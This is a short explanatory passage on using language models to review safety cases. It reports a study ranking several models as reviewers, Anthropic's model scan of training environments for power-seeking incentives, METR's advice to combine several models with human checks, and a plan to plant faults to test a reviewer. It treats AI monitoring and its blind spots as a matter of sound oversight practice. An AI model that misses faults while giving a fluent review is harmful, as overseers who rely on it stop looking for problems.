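Four person-months is a lot of work for one round of comments on one public paper, and industrial safety cases can be far longer. Yu and colleagues write that one for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, which is why they tested whether language models could help.

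In a trial of language models as reviewers of assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, then GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. None was reliable enough to replace a human reviewer.

The study scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. None of these scores measures how many known faults a model missed, which is what a safety team most needs to know before relying on the model. A fluent review that overlooks a wrong version number could be worse than no review, because the team may stop looking for faults.

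Developers already use models for related checks. Anthropic had a model scan its training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff did a basic check of those environments by hand. METR recommended using several different models for important reviews of this kind, ideally with people verifying the models' judgements, so that the result does not depend on one model's blind spots.

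The bank could test how far to trust an automated reviewer by planting ten faults in a copy of its safety case. These could include a test report for the wrong release, the term "serious problem" left undefined, and nine near-identical tests presented as nine separate findings. The bank could then give the copy to the automated reviewer and a human reviewer, and compare how many faults each catches.
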